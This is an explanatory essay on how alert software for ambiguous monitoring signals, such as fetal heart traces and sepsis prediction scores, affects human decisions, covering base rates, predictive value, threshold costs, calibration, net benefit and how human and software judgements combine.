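# Does automated decision support improve human judgement on ambiguous monitoring signals?

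## Monitoring signals and the software that helps people read them

Decision support is software that interprets a signal from monitoring equipment and informs a person, who still makes the decision. Midwives use it to interpret a baby's heart rate during labour, and ward nurses use it for blood pressure and breathing. Engineers have begun to use it on the logs of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. There, the software is often an AI monitor, a model or classifier that reads another AI system's activity and flags it.

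Decision support often changes what people do, but less often changes what happens to the patient or system they are monitoring. A benefit can be lost at any step between the signal and the outcome.

### What makes a signal ambiguous

Cardiotocography (CTG) has been in use since the 1960s, but its traces are still hard to read. A trace plots the baby's heart rate, usually measured by an ultrasound sensor on the mother's abdomen, and the contractions of the uterus over time. *Computerised Cardiotocography Analysis for the Automated Detection of Fetal Compromise during Labour* (Mendis, Palaniswami and colleagues, 2023) explains that contractions can press on the umbilical cord or reduce the blood supply through the placenta. If this leaves the baby short of oxygen for long enough, acid builds up in its tissues and can injure the brain. The baby's nervous system changes the heart rate when oxygen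 falls, so the trace gives indirect evidence of a shortage.

Monitoring signals are indirect evidence because the same pattern can appear in harmless and dangerous cases. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists' guideline *Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (2025) lists possible causes of a fetal heart rate that fluctuates by five beats a minute or fewer: the baby is asleep, a drug has reached it, the mother is dehydrated, the mother's blood is too acidic, or the baby's is. Only the last of these is the emergency that monitoring is meant to detect. One study in the guideline also suggests that in about 8% of recordings late in labour, clinicians may be following the mother's pulse by mistake.

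ACOG sorts traces into three categories. Category I is normal and strongly predicts that the baby is well at that moment. Category III is abnormal, requires prompt action and accounts for fewer than 1% of traces. All other traces are category II, "indeterminate". Most women in labour have a category II trace, according to *Intrapartum Fetal Monitoring*, a 2020 review for family doctors, and these traces range from clinically normal to rapidly developing acidosis.

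Trained readers disagree about monitoring signals. In *Interobserver agreement among midwives in cardiotocography interpretation using the 2015 FIGO guidelines*, Neri, Ramirez Zegarra and colleagues (2025) gave six midwives at one Italian hospital the same 100 traces, the same written guideline and no time limit. They measured agreement with kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Overall kappa was 0.35, and for traces in the "suspicious" middle category it was 0.25. The three senior midwives agreed with each other less (0.18) than the three juniors did (0.55), though three people is a very small group.

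Computers are good at consistency, but more consistent readings aren't necessarily more accurate, because people can agree and be wrong together. In *Large-scale analysis of interobserver agreement and reliability in cardiotocography interpretation during labor*, Ben M'Barek, Ben M'Barek and colleagues (2024) collected 2,950 readings from 120 clinicians, who had to predict whether the baby's blood would be too acidic at birth. It was in half the cases, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The clinicians scored 58% overall, 80% on the worst cases and 44% on cases just below the cut-off. Yet the majority readings of obstetricians, midwives and trainees matched each other 82% of the time. The participants saw only 45 minutes of trace and a few facts about the pregnancy, so a midwife at the bedside may well do better.

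Staff can also confirm whether a baby was compromised only after the birth, if at all. The usual test measures the acidity (pH) of blood from the umbilical cord, and Mendis and colleagues list four different cut-offs that researchers have used to mark a baby as compromised. Intervention makes it harder to tell whether a suspicion was correct. All of the traces in the Italian study came from births by caesarean or with instruments. Suspected compromise was the reason in 46% of them, but only seven babies in the whole set had a cord pH below 7.1. Some of the others may have escaped harm because staff acted in time, and some were never in danger, but nobody can now tell which.

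Other signals are ambiguous too. A hospital patient's fast pulse can mean an infection or a recent walk to the bathroom. An AI agent that opens a file of passwords may be doing what its user asked.

### The chain from signal to outcome

Enrico Coiera, who studies health information systems at Macquarie University, proposed a way to trace where the benefit of such software goes. In his "information value chain", as Coiera (2019), in *Assessing Technology Success and Failure*, sets it out, a person interacts with a system, receives information, changes a decision, changes the care and finally changes the patient's outcome. Monitoring software adds some links at the front:

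1. The signal. A sensor or log records what is happening, with gaps and noise.
2. The score. Software turns the signal into a grade or a probability. The score has good calibration if stated risk agrees with observed frequency: of cases scored 10%, about 10% have the event.
3. The threshold. Somebody chooses the score at which the software marks a case. That mark is a flag, whether or not anyone sees it.
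4. The alert. This is a flag that the software delivers to a person, as a sound, a colour or a message. A silent flag goes into the record and nobody on duty sees it.
5. The human reading. The person notices the alert and weighs it against everything else they know.
6. The action. They call a doctor, order a test, stop the agent, or decide to wait.
7. The outcome. The patient recovers or does not.

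Cases drop out at every step between a patient's deterioration and a better outcome. Suppose that 100 patients on a ward deteriorate in a year and the software flags 80 of them (the numbers are invented). Staff read 60 of those alerts in time, but in 40 cases they had already noticed the problem, so they learn something new in only 20. They change the treatment in 15 of those, and in five the change comes early enough to alter the outcome. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the software catches 80% of deteriorating patients, even though it altered the outcome for only 5%.

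Coiera argues that events get rarer along the chain while each one becomes more valuable, and that a good result at one step does not guarantee a good result at the next. In decision theory, information that changes no decision has no value, however accurate it is. Two well-known problems can arise when a person reads an alert. Automation bias is giving a system's output too much weight, by accepting wrong advice or by missing what it did not flag. Alarm fatigue is responding more slowly or less often after many alerts that needed no action. Later steps can also fail. INFANT, a large British trial of software for reading fetal heart traces, led ACOG to suggest that identifying abnormal traces may not be enough to improve outcomes.

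Researchers distinguish process outcomes, which measure what staff did (tests ordered, time to treatment), from patient outcomes, which measure what happened to the patient (death, injury). Process outcomes are much easier to collect. *Digital patient safety interventions in primary care*, a 2026 review, covers 74 randomised trials, of which 59 included decision support. Process measures for medication safety appeared in 42 of the trials, while only 12 reported adverse events.

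### Displaying, interpreting and recommending

In everyday use, "decision support" covers several kinds of help without distinguishing them. Software can display a measurement, such as the heart rate on a screen at the nurses' station. It can interpret the measurement, for instance by marking a trace as abnormal. Or it can recommend an action, such as calling an obstetrician. These correspond roughly to the first three of four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Software that carries out the action without asking goes beyond decision support. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes the human's work as well as replacing parts of it, and can create new demands for coordination.

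The distinction matters when judging evidence, because people must interpret a better display themselves, whereas with a recommendation they mainly choose whether to accept it. It also matters in law. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary of US rules, lists four criteria that software must meet to avoid regulation as a medical device. The first is that the software must not be intended to analyse a medical image or a signal from a signal acquisition system. Software that interprets a fetal heart trace therefore counts as a device even if a clinician makes every decision.

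The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) advises clinicians not to rely primarily on computers to interpret fetal heart rate traces. It cites a deep-learning algorithm that missed about a fifth of the babies with dangerously acidic blood and wrongly flagged about a fifth of the others.

### Four results of a flag

Each monitored case ends in one of four ways. A hit is a real event that was flagged, and a miss is a real event that was not. A false alarm is a harmless case that was flagged, and a correct silence is a harmless case that was not.

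Campbell, Ratushnyak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the potential cost-effectiveness of a new computerised decision support tool*, report figures from 22,833 monitored labours in Oxford. Clinicians flagged labours without software. A labour counts as flagged if staff delivered the baby by caesarean or with instruments mainly because they presumed the baby was in trouble.

| | Baby severely compromised | Baby not severely compromised |
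|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 38 hits | 2,984 false alarms |
| Not flagged | 63 misses | 19,748 correct silences |

Four measures follow from the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of real events that get a flag: 38 of 101, or 38%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless cases that get none: 19,748 of 22,732, or 87%.
- The base rate is the share of all monitored cases in which the event is really present: 101 of 22,833, or about 0.4%.
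- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that turn out to be real events: 38 of 3,022, or about 1.3%.

So roughly one flag in 80 was right, although the clinicians correctly left 87% of the harmless cases alone. The proportion is this low mainly because true cases are rare, and any software that monitors for rare events will have the same problem. Their rarity also makes overall accuracy a useless measure, since someone who never flagged anybody would have been right in 99.6% of these labours. The table probably understates the clinicians' performance, because a baby saved from severe injury by a quick delivery would be counted as a false alarm.

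### How trials express a difference

In a randomised trial, patients or wards are assigned at random to get the decision support or not, so other differences between the groups tend to even out. A risk ratio is the share of people who have an event in one group divided by the share in the other, and 1 means no difference. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which events occur over time among people who have not yet had one. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate. If the trial were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true value.

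Trials have compared continuous electronic monitoring of the baby's heart with listening to it at intervals. In a pooled analysis that ACOG reports, continuous monitoring halved seizures in newborns (risk ratio 0.50, confidence interval 0.31 to 0.80). The risk ratio for deaths was 0.86, but its interval (0.59 to 1.23) includes 1, so the results are consistent with a modest benefit, no effect or a modest harm. Continuous monitoring clearly changed what staff did, as caesareans became more common (risk ratio 1.63, interval 1.29 to 2.07). Among these outcomes, the only clear benefit for babies was fewer seizures.

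### Three comparisons that people confuse

Claims that software "beats doctors" or that "humans and AI work best together" rest on different comparisons, which can give different results on the same data. For example, a nurse alone might spot 50 of 100 deteriorating patients, the software alone 80, and the nurse using the software 65, all with the same number of false alarms. The software then outperforms the nurse and improves the nurse's performance, but the nurse using the software does worse than the software alone.

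Comparing software alone with a person alone is the easiest test to run, because it can use old records. Mendis and colleagues describe a test of OxSys, a prototype for reading fetal traces, on the records of 22,790 labours. OxSys flagged 43.3% of the severely compromised babies and clinicians flagged 38.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. OxSys also raised somewhat fewer false alarms (14.4% against 16.3%). No midwife receives an alert in a test like this, so it covers only the links up to the threshold.

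Comparing people who have decision support with the software alone tests whether the people add anything, and often they do not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI. In the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This is a reason to ask who should make the decision, but it does not show that the support failed to help the person.

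Testing whether decision support improves human judgement requires comparing a person who has it with a person working alone. Charles Friedman's Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics (2009) states that a person working with an information resource is better than the same person unassisted. In *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era*, Payne, Chen and Longhurst (2026) argue that the theorem remains true and propose extending it to whole health systems. Despite its name, the theorem is an empirical claim, and it can fail for a particular tool on a particular ward.

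Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with AI outperformed people alone in experiments by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. This figure needs some discounting before it is applied to alerts, because results varied enormously between experiments and smaller experiments reported larger gains. The analysis also left out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, the kind of software behind many hospital alerts. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, partly fills that gap, since it covered mostly older kinds of AI and mostly decision tasks. It found a similar gain over people alone (0.64) and a similar shortfall against the better of people or AI working alone (0.23).

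These experiments mostly measure how well people perform a task. Testing the effect on patients takes a trial on working wards, where silent alerts make a good control. The software scores every patient in both groups but shows its alerts to staff in only one, so researchers can compare patients who crossed the same threshold and whose staff either saw the alert or did not.

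## Where to set the threshold for an alert

A low threshold catches more real events but also produces many more false alarms, and a high one does the reverse. The best threshold depends on how rare the event is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In practice, the choice often depends on how many cases staff have time to check.

### From a score to a flag

Hundreds of American hospitals use software to predict sepsis, a response to infection that damages the body's own organs. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, supplies a model that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Moving this threshold changes the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but doesn't make the software any better at telling patients with sepsis from those without it.

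Suppose that at some threshold the software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. A nurse who receives an alert wants to know the positive predictive value, the chance that this alert is real. Bayes' theorem gives it:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The share of flags that are real is the share of all patients who have the event and get a flag, divided by the share who get a flag for any reason. If the software flags 80% of patients who have the event and 10% of those who don't, the result depends heavily on the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, the software flags 80 of the 100 patients in every 10,000 who have the event and 990 of the 9,900 who don't, so 80 of 1,070 flags are real, or about 7.5%. At a base rate of 0.1%, only 8 of 1,007 flags are real, or about 0.8%.

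Dividing 1 by the predictive value gives the number of alerts the software raises for each real event it catches, which is about 13 on the first ward and 126 on the second. Even if the software caught every real event on the second ward, the predictive value there would rise only to 1%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 7.4%. The same calculation applies to a company that searches AI agents' logs for rare misconduct.

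### What a miss costs and what a false alarm costs

Whether 13 alerts per real event is too many depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a particular patient has the event. If staff act, they pay for a false alarm only when the patient is fine, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. If they do nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

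*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the alert threshold is a 5% risk. Conversely, setting a 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 false alarms for each real event among patients at the threshold. Most flagged patients will have a higher risk, so there should be fewer false alarms per real event across all alerts.

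*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting nine unnecessary major operations for each one on a real cancer. The researchers consulted clinicians in different countries, who considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. At 40%, a missed cancer counts as only one and a half times as bad as an unnecessary operation. Data about the model cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how much weight to give each harm.

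C_miss is the benefit lost by not acting, so it depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk is above 10%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. An alert usually sends a nurse to a bedside, which is much less burdensome than a drug or an operation, so its threshold can be lower still. But each false alert may also add to alarm fatigue, which is hard to quantify.

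Hospitals often set thresholds without weighing the harm of a miss against that of a false alarm. Some require a fixed sensitivity, such as 90%. Others use the Youden method, which picks the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. Van Calster and colleagues object to both for this reason. The Youden method in effect puts the threshold at the base rate, so the weight it gives a miss depends on how common the event is, not on anyone's judgement of the harm. It treats a miss as about 32 times as bad as a false alarm if the event affects 3% of patients, and as equally bad if it affects half of them.

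### Why the score has to be calibrated

The cost rule compares a probability with a threshold, so it works only if the score is a well-calibrated probability. A score can rank cases correctly without being well calibrated. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect ranking.

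Vickers and colleagues show the difference between ranking patients and estimating their risk by dividing all the predictions of a prostate cancer model by ten. The ranking stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change. But a man whose risk is 40% is now told that it is 4%, declines a biopsy and may have an aggressive cancer that nobody finds. The ovarian model has a milder form of this problem. In a test on 894 women its AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. A surgeon who operated at a predicted risk of 10% was therefore using a threshold somewhat higher than 10%.

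Scores from Epic's current sepsis model also can't be read as probabilities. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the model silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in New England, and note that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. After they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, the average gap between score and observed frequency was about five percentage points, which is larger than the share of patients who had sepsis (2.9%). A hospital that used the cost rule to choose a 5% risk threshold therefore couldn't simply set the alert to a score of 5.

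The hospital can fix this fairly easily by using its own records to find the score at which 5% of patients turned out to have sepsis, or by refitting the scores to those records. Neither fix improves the ranking, because the patients stay in the same order.

Sometimes a hospital has to choose between a model that ranks patients better and one that is better calibrated. *Decision curve analysis* describes such a choice between two prostate cancer models. One had the higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated, and neither AUROC nor calibration shows which model is better to use.

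### Net benefit

Net benefit combines ranking, calibration and cost in one number. It counts the real events that a model catches and subtracts the false alarms, converted at the exchange rate that the threshold implies:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the threshold probability. At a threshold of 5%, t / (1 − t) is 1/19, so 19 false alarms cancel out one correctly flagged event. A model has to beat two simple alternatives, flagging nobody (which always scores zero) and flagging everybody.

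On the ward with a base rate of 1%, the software caught 80 events and raised 990 false alarms among 10,000 patients. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the false alarms cancel out 990/19 ≈ 52 of those catches, so the result is as good as catching 28 events with no false alarms. Flagging every patient would score −421. On the ward with a base rate of 0.1%, the software scores 8 − 53 = −45, so the staff there would do better to switch it off. It would also do harm on the first ward if a miss were only nine times as bad as a false alarm (80 − 110 = −30).

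Since people disagree about the harms of false alarms and missed cases, researchers usually plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues warn against using the curve to choose the best threshold. They advise clinicians to agree first on a reasonable range based on the harms involved, and then check whether the model does better across that range than alerting for every patient or for none. Dutta and colleagues found that the Epic model provided net benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms are given little weight.

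Net benefit favors decision support in one respect, because it counts every real event the software flags as a benefit, including those that staff had already noticed.

### The Epic sepsis model, then and now

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) is the best-known test of an alert threshold. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019 at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these, or 7%.

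At Michigan's threshold of 6, the software flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. It missed 1,709 cases, for a sensitivity of 33%. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so clinicians would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one real case. Its AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains much of the gap. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way partly predicts that a doctor has already noticed the sepsis. The Michigan researchers removed scores that came after the intervention. They found that an alert could have made a difference for only 183 of the flagged patients, who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.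 That is about 38 flags for each such patient.

In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that hospitals must tune the model before they use it, and that Michigan's threshold was low. Epic said a low threshold suited a rapid response team trying to catch as many cases as possible, while a higher one would give nurses and doctors fewer false alarms. This is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed more sepsis cases than the two thirds the model missed at Michigan's threshold.

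According to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the score was supposed to be the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours, so a threshold of 6 accepts about 16 false alarms per real event. By the 2021 counts, using the model at that threshold was worthwhile only if a miss was between about seven and 17 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range, Michigan would have done better to ignore the flags, and above it, to evaluate every patient.

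In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can train on its own records. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The study ran both versions on the same patients, in 227,091 hospital encounters across four health systems. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the health system, and the old one's was between 0.65 and 0.84. When both were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

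Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts without training it on local records. Their figures fall in the same range as the others:

| Version and study | Base rate | Sensitivity | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, Wong and colleagues (2021) | 7% | 33% | 12% |
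| Second version, Wong and colleagues (2026) | 1.8–6.4% | 60% | 13–26% |
| Second version, Dutta and colleagues (2026) | 2.9% | 82% | 11% |
| Second version, Tuttle and colleagues (2026) | 3.3% | 62% | 14.5% |

The studies defined sepsis differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The second version is still clearly better, but most of its flags are false. Michigan's results in the two Wong studies show why. Specificity there was 83% both times and sensitivity rose from 33% to 60%, but the predictive value rose only from 12% to 13% because the base rate fell from 7% to 4.1%. If the base rate had stayed at 7%, Bayes' formula would give a predictive value of about 21%.

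The 60% figure also makes the second version look a little better than it is. This version gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count comes back, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses lowers sensitivity there to about 42%.

All four rows of the table count each hospital stay once, but staff receive alerts one at a time. Tuttle and colleagues also checked, hour by hour, whether a high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. Measured this way, the predictive value was about 4% instead of 14.5%, or 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUROC was 0.62 instead of 0.86. Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first to reduce the burden on staff. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to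 0.53, barely better than chance. They suspect that early false alerts silenced later correct ones.

### When staff time sets the threshold

The cost rule assumes that somebody is free to respond to every alert, which is often untrue. *Partial VOROS* (2025) defines an alert budget by requiring that true positives plus false positives not exceed κ, the number of alerts that staff can handle. If the team on the ward in the earlier example can check only 500 of its 10,000 patients, it can't use a threshold that flags 1,070, even if the cost rule recommends it.

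*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) models a sepsis workflow that a hospital system was considering. Patients whose scores pass the threshold go on a watch list. A physician assistant checks the list but can monitor only a limited number of patients per shift, and patients already in treatment take up some of that capacity. When the list is too long, some patients who need treatment get it late. A threshold that works on a quiet night could therefore be too low on a busy one.

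A limit on the number of interventions can matter more to the threshold than how anyone weighs missed cases against false alarms. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) tested many combinations of ethical priorities on several models and datasets, with a cap on interventions. The cap determined the threshold in 73% to 90% of the combinations, though that share depends on how tight a cap the researchers chose. Without the cap, the software caught 98% to 99% of real cases but called for about four times as many interventions as the cap allowed.

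If staff work down the list from the highest score until their time runs out, only the ranking matters and the score needn't be calibrated. But the limit on their time still implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) shows that the best classifier under a capacity limit is an ordinary Bayes rule with a different assumed base rate. The same shift can be expressed as a change in the relative weight given to misses and false alarms. If the team's time runs out at patients with a 20% risk, the hospital is acting as if a miss were only four times as bad as a false alarm. If its doctors believe a miss is 19 times as bad, all the patients with risks between 5% and 20% are worth checking, but nobody is checking them. The hospital would need a calibrated score to use this as an argument for hiring another nurse.

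### Graded alerts

A yes/no alert looks the same for a patient with a 6% risk and a patient with a 60% risk. Graded alerts have several severity levels, each with its own response, and the cost rule gives each response its own threshold. If an unneeded nurse visit is 1/49 as bad as a miss, a visit is worth making once the risk reaches 2%. If an unneeded call to the emergency team is 1/9 as bad as a miss, the threshold for calling them is 10%.

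Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, tested a score with two alert thresholds on about 1.8 million past admissions. The score predicts whether a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. The moderate threshold had a sensitivity of 51.8% and a positive predictive value of 9.0%, compared with 38.6% and 14.2% for the high threshold. The moderate threshold also gave more warning, a median of 16 hours compared with five.

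The 9.0% includes patients who were also above the high threshold. Among patients who would get only the moderate alert, only about 4% of flags were correct, or one in 23. A moderate alert is therefore worth sending only if responding to it takes very little work, such as taking an extra set of vital signs.

Hospitals can also use alert levels to keep alerts rare. Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, built amber and red alerts for a hospital in Wigan, England. They compared them with a score of 7 on NEWS2, the standard British score for vital signs, where 7 calls for an emergency response. A score of 20 on their own scale performed about as well, but they set amber at 50 and red at 80 to reduce alerts. Of the red alerts, 60% were correct, compared with 16% for NEWS2. Much of this gain must come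 from the stricter setting. The test group of 2,625 patients also included only about 87 who deteriorated.

### Why thresholds decay

A threshold that suits a hospital can become unsuitable within weeks if the patients change. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) tracked alerts from the first Epic model as COVID-19 arrived. In the three weeks before a hospital system's first case, about 9% of its patients set off an alert each day, and three weeks after it, 21% did. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan's nurses complained, and the hospital paused the alerts.

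The researchers did not measure the alerts' accuracy, and it may not have fallen, because hospitals had cancelled planned surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. Even so, a threshold that produces a manageable number of alerts for one group of patients can overwhelm staff with another.

Patients also differ between hospitals, so a threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version of the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. With the second version, the score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia.

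A change in the base rate also changes what a score means. Suppose a score is calibrated on a ward where 1% of patients have the event, and that share then falls to 0.1%. If sick and healthy patients otherwise look the same as before, a stated risk of 5% now corresponds to a real risk of about 0.5%. Thresholds don't always become outdated quickly, though. Dutta and colleagues found no week-by-week decline in the second version's performance over five and a half months.

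Alerts can also distort the data used to set a threshold. Suppose software flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment, and early treatment prevents ten of those cases. The records then show ten cases among 100 flags, so the predictive value appears to have halved because the alerts led to effective treatment. A hospital that raised its threshold in response would withdraw alerts from patients they were helping. A model retrained on those records would underestimate the danger of the warning signs.

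Alerts can also make software look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study counts a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician has ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They found that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch to the new version, which is reassuring but can't rule out the effect. Any such bias would also favour the new version in the comparison with the old one, because only the new version's alerts reached staff.

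The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for care.

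## How a person and an alert combine into one judgement

A nurse who receives an alert has to combine two assessments, the software's and their own, into one decision. The combination can be more accurate than either assessment alone, as long as the nurse and the software make different mistakes and each assessment gets roughly the right weight. In experiments, people usually do better with software's advice than without it, but they often give it too much or too little weight and do worse than the software alone.

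### How well a judge separates harmless from dangerous cases

Psychologists measure this with d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory, the study of how people and machines pick out signals from noise. The theory assumes that each case gives a judge an impression of how dangerous it looks. Dangerous cases look worse on average, but some harmless cases look alarming and some dangerous ones look fine. d′ is the distance between the average impressions of harmless and dangerous cases, in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the judge can't tell harmless cases from dangerous ones.

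Researchers can calculate d′ from a judge's sensitivity and the share of harmless cases that set off a false alarm:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false alarm rate)

Here *z* turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 77% becomes 0.75. A judge who catches 77% of dangerous cases and raises a false alarm on 23% of harmless ones has a d′ of 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes two alarm systems for spotting faulty products in an experiment where half the products were faulty. The better system had a d′ of 2.6, and 90% of its alarms were correct. The worse one had a d′ of 1.05, and 70% of its alarms were correct.

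Fetal heart traces are much harder to judge. By this formula, OxSys, the prototype for reading them, had a d′ of about 0.9 on old records. The clinicians who had managed those labours had a d′ of about 0.7, though the records probably understate how well they did.

Moving the threshold for acting does not change d′, the measure of how well someone distinguishes signal from noise. If nurses with alerts catch more deteriorating patients and also call the doctor to more healthy ones, they may just have become more willing to act, without getting better at telling the two groups apart.

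### When two judges beat one

Suppose that a nurse and a piece of software each form an impression of every patient, and someone adds the two together with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. The gap between harmless and dangerous cases in the total is *w*₁d₁ + *w*₂d₂. The noise in the total depends on the weights and on *r*, the correlation between the two judges' errors, so

combined d′ = (*w*₁d₁ + *w*₂d₂) / √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + 2*r* × *w*₁*w*₂)

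If the errors are independent (*r* = 0), the best weights are proportional to each judge's own d′, and the formula reduces to

combined d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²)

Two independent judges with a d′ of 1.5 each therefore reach 2.12 together. *Tutorial on cue combination* gives the general rule that N equally good independent cues improve sensitivity by a factor of up to √N. The improvement comes from errors cancelling out. If a patient looks healthier to the nurse than they really are, the software's error is as likely to offset the nurse's as to add to it.

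Real judges often make the same errors, however. Software and a midwife reading the same fetal heart trace can both mistake a sleeping baby for one in trouble. For two equally good judges, the highest possible combined d′ is d′ × √(2/(1 + *r*)), where *r* is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, the pair with a d′ of 1.5 each reaches only 1.73, and at a correlation of 1 there is no gain, because the second opinion repeats the first. Sorkin and Dai (1993) showed in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection* that the performance of an ideal group depends on the number of judges, the correlation between them and how good each one is.

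Weights matter most when one judge is much better than the other. If a person has a d′ of 1.0, the software has a d′ of 2.5, and their errors are independent, the best weights give the software two and a half times as much influence as the person, and the pair reaches a d′ of 2.69. If the person weights both judgements equally, the pair reaches 2.47, slightly below the software alone.

Correlation between the person's errors and the alert's makes this worse. At a correlation of 0.4, the best weight for the person is zero, and equal weights give 2.09. The table shows these combinations and the share of judgements that would be correct if half the cases were dangerous and misses and false alarms were equally bad.

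| d′ of each judge | Correlation | Weights | Combined d′ | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0 | Best | 2.12 | 86% |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 | Best | 1.73 | 81% |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 1 | Any | 1.50 | 77% |
| 1.0 and 2.5 | 0 | Best | 2.69 | 91% |
| 1.0 and 2.5 | 0 | Equal | 2.47 | 89% |
| 1.0 and 2.5 | 0.4 | Best | 2.50 | 89% |
| 1.0 and 2.5 | 0.4 | Equal | 2.09 | 85% |

These figures are for a person who sees the software's full score. An ordinary alert only shows that the score passed a threshold, so it gives the person less information. If the person and the software judge independently, each with a d′ of 1.5, the person gets about 84% of cases right with a yes-or-no alert, compared with 77% alone and 86% with the full score. To get this benefit, the nurse has to act on weaker suspicion when there is an alert and require stronger suspicion when there isn't.

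People can combine their opinions well. In *Dyadic interaction enhances sensitivity and shifts decision criterion*, pairs of people who looked for changes in pictures of natural scenes had higher sensitivity than the better member of each pair. Individuals who judged the same pictures twice did not improve. The pairs also became more willing to report a change, apparently to avoid missing one. Their higher sensitivity may come partly from being able to ask each other how sure they are and what they saw, which most alerts don't allow.

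### What the pooled experiments found

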